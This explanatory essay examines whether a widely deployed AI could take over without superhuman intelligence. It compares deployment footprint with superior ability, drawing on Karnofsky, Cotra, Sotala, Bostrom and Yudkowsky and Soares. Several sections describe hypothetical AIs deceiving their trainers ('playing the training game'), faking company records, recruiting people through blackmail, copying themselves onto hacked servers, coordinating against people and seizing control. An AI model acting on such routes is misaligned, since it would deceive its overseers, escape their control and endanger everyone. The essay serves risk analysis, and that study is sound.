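# Could a widely deployed AI take over without superhuman intelligence?

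## What the claim says

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems seize power in a way that deprives humanity of control over its future. Most arguments that one could happen involve a system so much better than people at planning, persuasion and invention that it would find some route to power from almost any starting point. Another argument starts from wide deployment. If the same model works inside thousands of firms and public bodies, people have already given it money to spend, code to change and official letters to answer. That access might let it take over even if it weren't intelligent enough to do so otherwise.

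In an invented but ordinary case, one company trains a model and rents it out. A bank uses the model to write code for its payments software, and an engineer reads each change before it goes live. A ministry uses it to answer mail from the public. The model sends routine replies by itself and passes difficult letters to an official. A firm that supplies both the bank and the ministry uses it to approve invoices, and the model pays any invoice under 5,000 euros without asking anyone.

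Now suppose that the model has a goal that none of these people gave it and that they would reject if they knew of it. At the bank it could write a flaw that looks like an honest mistake and that a tired engineer would approve. At the ministry it could mislead some of the people who write in, and it would see a lot of confidential mail. At the supplier it could pay for work that nobody did, 4,900 euros at a time. All of this is serious, but a dishonest employee could do any of it, which is why organisations have auditors. The difference is that the model does all three jobs at once, and ten thousand others like them, which no employee does. The dispute is over whether that difference matters, and under what conditions.

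### Models, instances and integrators

A *model* is the trained program itself, and an *instance* is one running copy of it, with its own instructions, memory and tools. The bank, the ministry and the supplier each run their own instances, so it is imprecise to say that "the model" holds all three jobs. The instances share whatever dispositions training produced, because they are the same program, but they do not automatically share information. The bank's instance cannot read the ministry's mailbox, and unless someone has connected the two, it may have no evidence that the ministry uses the model at all.

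An *integrator* is a firm or public body that builds someone else's model into its own product or work. All three organisations in the example are integrators, and they, more than the developer, decide what an instance can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, prepared with help from over 100 experts, calls the result a *system*, meaning a model together with the interface, filters and other software that make it usable.

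They define *misalignment* broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Misalignment in this sense already exists, and one of their examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that occasionally threatened its users. A takeover would require a narrower and more persistent kind, so in the takeover argument a *misaligned model* is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A chatbot that threatens a user in one conversation and is harmless in the next may not be pursuing any goal. Whether training will produce models with such persistent goals is a separate question, and how widely a model is used does not answer it. The argument from deployment is about what a misaligned model could achieve if it were widely used.

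In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reserves the term "takeover" for the full disempowerment of humanity, and distinguishes it from an AI merely escaping onto the internet to have more freedom and resources. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes takeover as the disenfranchisement of all humans. Under these definitions, a model that emptied the bank in the example would not have taken over, and neither would one that ran undetected on stolen servers for a year.

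### What makes up a footprint

Bengio and colleagues say three things would have to come together before AI systems escaped human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the systems an opportunity. The argument from deployment concerns how far an environment with more opportunities could make up for weaker capabilities.

To describe those surroundings they use three factors, which they take from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*:

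- *Criticality* is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI works with. Energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms rank high.
- *Access* covers the channels and resources through which an AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection, rented computing power, conversations with users, or the ability to call other software.
- *Permissions* are the actions it may take with that access, for example running code, starting a payment or opening an account, without asking a person first.

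Access and permission are easy to confuse. The supplier's instance has access to the payment system and permission to pay sums under 5,000 euros. If the payment software itself refuses larger sums, the limit holds whatever the model's goals are, at least until the model finds a way round the software. If the limit is only a line in the model's instructions, a misaligned instance has access to the whole account, because the instruction is only a request. The two arrangements have much the same effect when the model is well-behaved.

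An AI can also have more power than its formal permissions suggest. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, imagines a system that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so in effect the system makes all the decisions.

Each of these three factors describes a single deployment. The argument from deployment also depends on a fourth, the number of deployments. Together, the four make up a model's *deployment footprint*: how many places use it, what it can reach there, what it is allowed to do there, and how important those places are. The *footprint claim* is that a large footprint can replace some or all of the superhuman ability that takeover arguments usually assume.

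The four parts cannot simply be added together. Ten thousand instances that draft marketing copy may be less useful to a misaligned model than a single instance in the control room of a power grid. So we can learn little about a footprint from the user counts that companies often publish unless we also know what the instances can reach and who checks their work.

### Access that people grant and access that a model takes

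The supplier granted the model access when it connected the model to its payment system to get its invoices paid. A model could also take access, by copying itself onto a machine that nobody gave it or by breaking into someone else's network. Stix and colleagues similarly describe systems that acquire resources "through humans or independently", and Bengio and colleagues include both possibilities in their condition that systems "have or can gain" the access to cause harm.

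The footprint claim depends mainly on access that people have given the model. Breaking into a defended network takes skill, so an argument that assumes the model is skilled enough to gain access anywhere relies on superior ability rather than wide deployment.

Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the ministry's instance talks an official into handing over an administrator's password. The official formally granted it, but only because the instance persuaded them, so it seems right to count the password as taken. Sotala classifies such cases the same way. He lists social manipulation alongside technical weakness as a means of escape, and separates both from voluntary release, in which the people in charge choose to let an AI loose. Their reasons include commercial pressure, crime, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. Commercial pressure and confidence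 matter most for the footprint claim, because together they describe how most organisations come to adopt any software.

A grant of access can also make it easier for an instance to gain more. Bengio and colleagues observe that an instance with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or to copy out a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that largely determine its behaviour. A customer-service chatbot has no such opportunities. The skill an instance needs to take more therefore depends on what its integrator gave it at the start, and any estimate of a footprint that counts only the official grants will be too low.

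### How much power counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the usual bar, a *decisive strategic advantage*. Sotala quotes him as defining this as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala added a lower bar, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more.

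An actor can clear the lower bar without superhuman intelligence and still fall far short of the higher one. Sotala points out that a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with an ordinary human mind. In the terms above, that person has extreme criticality, extreme permissions and exactly one placement. The war would cause vast destruction, but the person who started it would not rule the world afterwards. To rule, a misaligned model would have to hold on to power while everyone else tried to take it back, and a footprint large enough to cause such destruction may be of little use for that.

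The lower bar still matters to people whose main worry is takeover. Sotala argues that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI project to go out of control does more damage. He also doubts that a misaligned system would always wait until it could win outright, because it might act early despite poor odds if it expected a rival system to move first.

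### Three strengths of the claim

In the standard argument, an AI gains the power to take over through superior ability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines a version based on agents much more intelligent than people. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recall early scenarios in which a few misaligned AIs rapidly invent technology far more powerful than anything people have. The claim that a widely deployed AI could take over without superhuman intelligence can mean three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

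1. **The weak version.** A large footprint lowers the ability that a takeover needs. The system may still have to be superhuman, but less so.
2. **The middle version.** A large footprint is enough at roughly human-level ability, provided that the instances coordinate.
3. **The strong version.** A large footprint is enough even if the instances never coordinate.

*Coordination* means that several instances act on one plan, either by exchanging messages or by each working out what the others will do. *Collusion* is coordination by AI systems against the interests of the people they work for.

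The strong version implies the middle one, and the middle one implies the weak one, but the reverse does not hold. The weak version is hard to deny, since a thief who already has the keys needs less skill than one who does not. But it is not very informative until someone estimates how much wide deployment lowers the intelligence required, because a drop from vastly superhuman to slightly less vastly superhuman would give nobody a reason to change their plans.

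The access that integrators have actually granted matters to all three versions, because little follows from wide deployment if it comes with little access. Coups, in which a few people in the right posts seize a whole state, and botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's command, provide some evidence about when position turns into power. Because both involve someone giving orders or participants sharing a plan, they bear on the weak and middle versions but are almost no help with the strong one. The middle version depends on whether copies of a model can act together. If they cannot, it is still true but describes something that never happens. The amount of planning a takeover requires also matters, because it determines whether human-level ability is enough or whether wide deployment only reduces how far above human level the AI must be.

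The word "takeover" fits the strong version badly, because if ten thousand instances each follow their own course, perhaps nobody has seized power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even where no AI gains it. Bengio and colleagues call one such outcome *passive* loss of control, in which broad adoption undermines human control because people rely on AI too heavily for decisions and other important functions. In *active* loss of control, AI systems themselves work to undermine human control. A defender of the strong version has to show that uncoordinated acts could add up to a seizure of power, or else argue for passive loss, which is a different claim about an outcome that may be just as bad.

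People who have thought about these questions tend towards one of four positions. The first, which is the middle version of the claim, is that numbers and access can replace superior intelligence. Holden Karnofsky argued something close to this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), about "merely human-level" AIs that outnumber people and coordinate against them. The second, which Bostrom holds, is that superior ability decides the outcome. People who hold this view can readily accept the weak version, since wide deployment would only speed up a system that was going to win anyway. The third is that access gives little power without coordination, because separate instances behind separate controls would commit many small frauds but not take over. The fourth, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that dependence on AI is dangerous even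 if no AI plans a takeover, since people could hand over so much of the running of society that no AI would need to seize it.

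## The case that numbers and access can replace superior intelligence

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, says he thinks AIs with roughly human skills could defeat humanity, leaving people dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. They could do this without superior intelligence because there could soon be about as many of them as there are people, with as much money and equipment. He also briefly covers the usual argument for an AI takeover, which relies on superior intelligence, and expects it to convince many readers.

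### How one model becomes several hundred million workers

Karnofsky imagines an AI that arrives around 2036. It has no body, but it can do any work that a person could do remotely from a computer. Because it is a program, its owner can run as many copies as the available computing power allows.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky compares this to the difference between what Microsoft spent developing Windows and what it costs him to run Windows on his own computer. When training ends, the developer still has the machines and can use them to run many copies of the model.

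Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one running copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second.

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so this comes to a little over 300 million years of running time, enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. The machines used for training could run about 300 million copies at once if training lasted a year, or about 900 million if it lasted four months.

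Several hundred million copies would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one, and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so 300 million copies would equal 6% of it, within the 5 to 10% range he gives.

At this point people would still outnumber the AIs by more than ten to one. Karnofsky argues that the AI population could then grow to match the human one. Copies with the skills of highly paid scientists, software engineers or traders could earn money to rent more machines, and some could look for ways to run each copy on less computation. Both would allow more copies to run, and the new copies could add to the earnings and research. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions. This half of the argument is less certain than the division, since growth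 on that scale needs customers, chips and electricity as well as clever workers.

This is a 2022 forecast about a system that nobody had built, and it doesn't show how many copies of a model run today. Its two inputs, the computation needed to train and to run an AI able to transform the economy, come from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes about a tenth of the computation in her central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036. He chose these figures for a world where such AI comes early, and he says that her central assumptions would give even more copies. At 2021 prices, when a dollar bought roughly 10^17 FLOP, training on this scale would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output, so the forecast also depends on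 computation becoming much cheaper.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If a model needed a thousand times more computation to do a person's work, its owner could run about 300,000 copies, which is enough to staff a very large company but not to rival humanity. Human-level performance might well arrive first in this form, because developers can often get better work out of a model by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

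Even if Karnofsky's figure is right, one can find his takeover scenario plausible and still doubt that it depends much on having hundreds of millions of copies. The supplier in the earlier example would struggle to use a million new staff, because someone would have to divide up the work, decide who reports to whom, and stop teams from promising different things to the same customer. Scientific research may be easier to divide up than most work, and AIs could manage other AIs, so perhaps this would only cause delay. A harder limit is that turning ideas into power takes time. A new drug needs trials and a new chip needs a factory, however many minds worked on the design. If competitors had comparable AI within a year or two, many of the copies might have produced little except plans by then.

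Governments probably wouldn't leave such a system to its developer either. A state that feared a rival's lead might move the servers to a guarded site with its own power supply and put the AIs to work on weapons and surveillance. The AIs would then have a defended base and permission to design weapons there, without having deceived anyone. Ten thousand copies in that position might be more dangerous than a hundred million working on medicines. This possibility counts against Karnofsky's emphasis on numbers but supports the footprint claim, because the danger would depend more on what the copies can reach and what their owners let them do.

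### Why the AIs would need somewhere safe

Karnofsky grants that people's ability to unplug servers would make things harder for hostile AIs. If the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and the AI population would collapse. So before they fight, the AIs need at least one place, which he calls an "AI headquarters", where they can keep servers and factories running whatever people decide. In an appendix, he describes how they might get one in two scenarios.

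In one scenario, people deploy AI everywhere because it is profitable. AIs take part in decisions at the top of companies, and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. They are hostile by assumption, but they mostly behave for a long time, and people keep deploying more of them. People occasionally catch one stealing or lying, but the world keeps using AI. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when most of the population avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government and waits until it can act together. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too, and that people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly.

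These AIs could get a headquarters in several ways. They could recruit people by deceit or blackmail, or by honestly promising to treat them well afterwards. The recruits would buy property and rent servers in their own names, and the authorities would have trouble telling the operation from an ordinary business. AIs inside a large company could fake its records, so that managers believed thousands of copies were working on the company's products when those copies were using the machines for something else. If AIs already operated enough military equipment, they could defend territory themselves or make a deal with a government to help them hold it.

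The headquarters would then grow. Its AIs could trade, buy more property, design weapons and build robots, until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many relatively small countries today. When it attacked, copies elsewhere would help. People could shut down each copy they caught helping, but they would be giving up servers and robots they needed for their own defence.

In the other world, people are cautious and run very few AIs. Karnofsky considers this more dangerous in many ways. The world's computers could run an enormous number of AI copies, but hardly any computers are doing so, a situation he describes with researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that found enough security holes could copy itself onto a few servers, recruit a few helpers and earn money to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like people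 running a trading firm.

This cautious world is hard to cite in support of the footprint claim, because its lone AI has almost no footprint. It has to break into systems that widely deployed AIs can already log in to, so its success depends on its skill at hacking, persuasion and business. Karnofsky doesn't think it has to be superhuman at these, since reasonably competent people already find plenty of security holes. A talented human criminal starts from much the same place and doesn't end up ruling the world, but the AI can also copy itself. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends mostly on numbers, and wide deployment is one way to get them. Wide deployment also supplies the bank accounts, servers and drones that the AIs would otherwise have to steal.

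### What Karnofsky takes as given

Karnofsky openly assumes that, for "some weird reason", people keep building AIs that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He leaves the reasons for other essays and asks only what would happen next. His claim is that AIs could overthrow humanity if they had human-level skills, came to rival humanity in numbers and resources, wanted to overthrow it, and acted together. Someone could agree with this and still put the chance of a takeover close to zero, because they think AIs won't want one or won't cooperate.

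Karnofsky finds it worrying enough that AIs could end civilisation if they tried. Very few things could, so he thinks people about to build one should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. But some groups of people could also do terrible damage if they tried. The world's farmers have the numbers and the access to starve nearly everyone else by agreeing to stop selling food. Nobody prepares for this, because farmers have no common wish to do it and could never organise it in secret. Most of the danger in Karnofsky's scenario likewise comes from the AIs' shared aim and coordination, which he assumes. AIs may be unlike farmers in this, particularly if they are all copies of one program, but he doesn't try to settle whether copies would cooperate.

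His reply to the balance-of-power objection depends on the same premise. The objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each can use its own to hold the others in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together against them. The outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. He doesn't see communication as much of an obstacle, and suggests in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The reply works if his premise holds, but otherwise the objection stands, because an AI that doesn't join the revolt may well be defending against it.

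In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky describes several happier futures. In one, safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. So whether a larger AI population is good or bad news depends on how much of it is misaligned, which can't be worked out from its size alone.

In the same interview Karnofsky says that the entire case for extreme concern could assume that AI never becomes smarter than a human. But he has a high standard for "human-level": these AIs would be as capable as the *most capable* people. He also says that the speed of change is the central theme for him, and that if people had the option of adapting to AI as it developed, he would be tempted to work on other problems. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the large AI companies,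 and reminds listeners of it himself.)

Three hundred million copies of that quality doing research would far outnumber the world's scientists, and Karnofsky expects them to develop new weapons, among other things. His claim about intelligence is only that no single copy would be smarter than a person. The population as a whole would still be superhuman at research. A reader who doubts that AIs could out-invent humanity will therefore find this argument only a little easier to accept than the one about superintelligence.

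### Handing AIs power because it pays

Karnofsky says briefly that people would deploy AI widely because of the economic gains. Kaj Sotala had examined those incentives more closely in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016. He was answering critics who say that an AI takeover requires a long chain of events, all of which must occur. He replies that there are several routes, any one of which could be enough. Someone might discover an efficient algorithm when hardware is plentiful, so that thousands or millions of AIs start running almost at once. An AI might design faster hardware for itself, or a smarter successor, and repeat the process. Or people might gradually hand over their work to machines, until AIs controlled large parts of society.

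The route through plentiful hardware is close to Karnofsky's argument. The gradual handover is the only route that relies on the AI's position, and it requires no sudden jump. Firms automate a job when a machine can do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. Once machines do the routine work, the remaining jobs need adaptability. These jobs make up a growing share of the economy, so an AI that can do them becomes increasingly profitable, and people have more and more reason to put it in charge.

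Competition adds to this, as Sotala (2016) argues in the next post of the series. A company run by an AI could take in more information, decide faster and avoid office politics, so companies without one would tend to lose to it. The cost of a malfunction may make large, established firms hesitate, but start-ups have a reason to take the risk because it gives them a chance to beat those firms. Sotala's example of businesses accepting such risk is automated trading, where firms trust software with enormous sums even though a glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. That's fair evidence that companies will grant software generous permissions when the profit is large enough, but it isn't evidence about whether software could keep the power it receives, because Knight's program wasn't trying to keep any.

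Armed forces are under similar pressure. Some missile-defence systems give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala notes that this may be too little time for a meaningful decision, even though the operators formally have the authority to make it. He thinks that officials could lose control in practice even without a deadline. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had observed that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes, and Sotala adds that following an AI's every recommendation would protect them even better. Sotala also describes a robot that detects hidden snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to trust it and shoot where it points, they are arguably already carrying out its orders.

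Just by being reliable, an AI could gain the power to decide things that people have stopped checking. It would not need to persuade anyone or break into anything, so in this case its position replaces superior intelligence. People could start checking again if they became suspicious, at least while some of them still knew how to do the work.

By 2018 Sotala seems to have claimed less for this route. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* gives the example of a "gradual takeover", in which corporations, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI systems. Upgrades turn some of these systems into general intelligences, which gradually start making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have built too much around the AIs, which are still giving them what they want. Sotala calls the result a *major* strategic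 advantage, enough for a catastrophe, whereas the 2016 post had listed the gradual handover among the ways to a *decisive* one.

In another example, he does give an AI a decisive advantage, but that AI is deployed in only one place. Google follows its strategic advice and grows more powerful. The AI also writes code that detects and sabotages other people's AI projects, and the code is too complicated for people to understand easily. Google eventually becomes the dominant power in the world. This AI succeeds because it is exceptionally good at strategy and programming. In these two examples, at least, the widely deployed AIs gain less than the AI deployed in one place.

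Sotala nevertheless has a good reason to care about the lower bar. He argues that people write about superintelligence because they assume it has whatever abilities a takeover requires, but he would rather ask which abilities those are and how strong they have to be. His candidates include biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI could be dangerous at one of these and mediocre at most other things, and how capable it had to be would depend on the defences it faced. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the 2018 post summarises, he says such abilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

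An AI with one crucial ability might destroy civilisation and itself in the same attack. A risk analysis that counted only world domination would leave this case out, which would be absurd if its purpose was to keep people alive. Still, some arguments that seem to support the claim that numbers and access can replace superior intelligence show only that an AI could cause a catastrophe, not that it could take over.

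### Which parts of the "Alex" story depend on deployment

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) follows an imaginary model, Alex, from training to revolt. A company called Magma trains Alex on many kinds of tasks, from games to software to business advice. People judge the results, and training pushes Alex towards whatever earns the highest reward. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this training method keeps working as the model grows, and that Magma takes only the most obvious safety measures. She chose this scenario because it's simple, and expected real development to be slower and more divided among specialised models.

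In the lab, Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and learns what its judges like. They usually like good work, but when they are wrong about something, Alex can get more reward by lying than by telling the truth. In Cotra's example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. She calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game": Alex looks safe and helpful at all times, and deceives people whenever that increases its reward. This strategy does limited harm as long as Alex stays in the lab, and Cotra compares it to what students and employees do to impress teachers and bosses.

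Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of internet-connected copies of Alex to work on research. When the work requires it, they can also spend money, hire people and operate machinery remotely. Each copy reads and writes far faster than a person. The copies design better chips and training methods, which make it possible to run more and smarter copies, and these do more research. Before long, Magma's staff understand what is going on about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can still check whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off, and they reward Alex on that basis.

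Cotra argues that under these conditions, Alex would get more reward by taking permanent control of it and defending that control against humans than by pleasing people. If Alex cares about something other than reward, freedom from human control would probably help it get that too. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it in training, Alex would mostly learn to wait for a better opportunity.

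Deployment and ability contribute to different steps.

| Step in the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Alex learns to make creative plans and understands how Magma trains it | Ability |
| Alex appears safe in every test and deceives its judges when that pays | Ability |
| Magma runs up to millions of copies and connects them to the internet | Deployment |
| Magma lets copies spend money, hire people or operate machinery | Deployment |
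| The copies speed up research and improve themselves | Superior ability, multiplied by the number of copies |
| Magma's staff can no longer follow the work | Both: the copies do the work, and they do it too fast for people to check |
| The copies overthrow human control | Superior ability, which by now exceeds that of humanity as a whole |

Without the deployment steps, Alex stays in the lab and flatters its judges, unless it escapes, which Cotra considers plausible but sets aside for simplicity. In her story, access turns a dishonest model into a dangerous one, but the takeover succeeds because of the copies' growing lead over humanity in science and technology. She argues that Alex would make its attempt once the odds were good enough, and the odds improve as that lead grows. If research had stayed at a pace that people could follow, Magma would have millions of dishonest workers with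 company credit cards, but it could still audit them. Explaining a takeover at that point would require Karnofsky's argument about numbers, including its premise that the copies act together. Cotra also treats the copies as one side in a conflict, a "civilization" with a common interest in escaping human control.

Alex also works deep inside one company rather than across many. All the copies work for Magma, which alone decides what they can reach and what they may do. The story leaves out the more fragmented arrangement that Eric Drexler envisages, in which many specialised systems share the work and none plans well outside its own domain. It is therefore better evidence about what might happen inside an AI company's own research department than about a model that works for thousands of banks, ministries and suppliers, each with its own records and auditors.

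## The case that superior ability decides the outcome

In Cotra's scenario, an AI called Alex takes over because its copies become better at science and technology than humanity is. Having millions of copies with money to spend only speeds this up. Many people who worry about AI takeover think any successful one would end this way. On this view, wide deployment is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a system far better than people at planning, hacking or persuasion could start with one computer and acquire the rest, and people could take back whatever they had given to a system no cleverer than themselves.

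### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers":

- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself more intelligent.
- *Strategizing*: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
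- *Social manipulation*: winning support, or talking its way out of human control.
- *Hacking*: stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, or breaking out.
- *Technology research*: creating weapons and surveillance.
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to spend on the takeover.

These are all skills. Money, machines and helpers come into the argument only as things the skills obtain.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any living person would not qualify if the world's security engineers, working together, could still keep it out.

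In his scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Over time the AI does most of this work, and its progress speeds up. It perhaps also develops any superpowers it still lacks. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. The scenario doesn't require any bank or ministry to adopt the AI.

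The AI might not need all six skills at the start. One that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. A reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggests that a brilliant manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with only ordinary social skills could probably do the same if it had made or stolen enough money.

With the bar this high, an AI with several superpowers would win almost by definition. The dispute is over whether any AI could get so far ahead. Bostrom argues from human history that slightly better mental faculties than other animals have made people dominant, so much better faculties should bring extreme power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, objects that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans and had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as "an elephant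 to a mouse". Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. The objection shows that extra intelligence doesn't always bring power, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can already do science, since science is a large part of what people have and elephants lack.

The guide also asks whether general intelligence was what made people powerful. Better ways of storing and passing on information might have mattered more. If so, many AI copies that pooled what they learned could become very powerful even if none was cleverer than a person. This is closer to Karnofsky's view than to Bostrom's.

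Another idea in the chapter supports Karnofsky's side. Bostrom asks how capable an agent would have to be to take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful, internally united and *unopposed*. He thinks it would not have to be very capable, and that humans are already intelligent enough. So an AI needs superpowers mainly because others will resist it. If wide deployment weakened that resistance, for example by putting the AI inside the systems people would use to fight back, the AI would need a smaller lead in ability.

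### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Their chapter on a fight between such an AI and humanity is titled "We'd Lose". *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists some of the doubts they answer in that chapter, including how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, and whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological lead.

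Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story about Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic, which escapes and spreads before it becomes superintelligent. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. The story could have skipped straight to superintelligence by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The expansion is the part of the story that most resembles Karnofsky's argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as optional.

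Proponents of this view are much surer that a more capable AI would win than of how it would win. This can be reasonable, since a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. But chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster can give a beginner a knight or even a queen and still win, though nobody can win with a bare king. Ability makes up for missing pieces only to a point, and the dispute over an AI's footprint is about where that point lies.

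Sable's abilities also make it hard to separate intelligence from resources. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a retelling of the story, notes that Sable has a human-like long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. The retelling changes both features, and its makers think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario.

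### Power from deployment and power from invention

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* contrasts two ways misaligned AI might gain power. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann write about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

In their "assisted decision-making" model, people use AGIs as personal assistants. The assistants manipulate their users emotionally and give them biased information. People delegate increasingly important decisions to them, including the design of more advanced AGIs, until the assistants effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations. In the "weapons development" model, AGIs design weapons more powerful than any that people have, gain access to factories that can make them, perhaps by hacking or persuasion, and use the weapons to extort or attack humanity.

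The assistants gain power by being widely deployed, possibly in millions or billions of copies, whereas a few of the weapons designers might be enough because their power comes from invention. Ngo and his co-authors support the weapons model by pointing out that new technology has often given some groups an overwhelming advantage over others, though those groups usually had soldiers and ships as well as better ideas.

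The early examples are modest in both cases. Many users of the chatbot Replika feel romantically attached to it, but that is far from letting it run a corporation. Researchers repurposed a drug-development AI to design toxins, but someone would still have to make them. Even in the weapons model, the AI therefore needs some access, though much less than in the other model and only in a few critical places. The model assumes that the AI is clever enough to get that access.

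### Getting access by being clever

The argument that an AI could use its ability to gain access depends on this assumption. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider an AI that might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do today, or persuade people to leave it plugged in. It could hack critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining power. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code, with engineering instructions, to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

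An AI that could do all this would need nothing from an integrator except a way to communicate. But it is unclear how much of this ability follows from intelligence. Rendall and his co-authors describe what such an AI could do mostly by analogy, with adults controlling children and people controlling gorillas. The analogies make the conclusion plausible, but they can't show how large a lead the AI would need.

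The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. A superintelligence gets access by definition if intelligence means getting what one wants, but if it means something narrower, such as skill at abstract reasoning, someone has to show that it leads to access. Presidents get much of their power from their office, which is an argument for footprint. But people differ much less in intelligence from one another than from gorillas, so a weak link between intelligence and power among people wouldn't tell us much about an AI that exceeded us by as much as we exceed gorillas.

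A disagreement in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion shows how access can depend on other people's consent. One reader worries that an AI could trade shares so well that it ends up with trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would close the stock markets before letting a single actor dominate them, and that people would then have to buy shares in person, on paper. A sensible AI would hide its gains behind thousands of accounts. But it would still need other people to keep honouring its fortune, and an AI that was superhuman only at trading might not foresee that they could refuse.

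The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of sudden takeovers for a related reason. His online debate with Yudkowsky considers UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to improve its own tools in secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answers that it would have to be doing something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. Both therefore think UberTool would need something extraordinary to succeed, but they disagree about whether self-improving AI would provide it.

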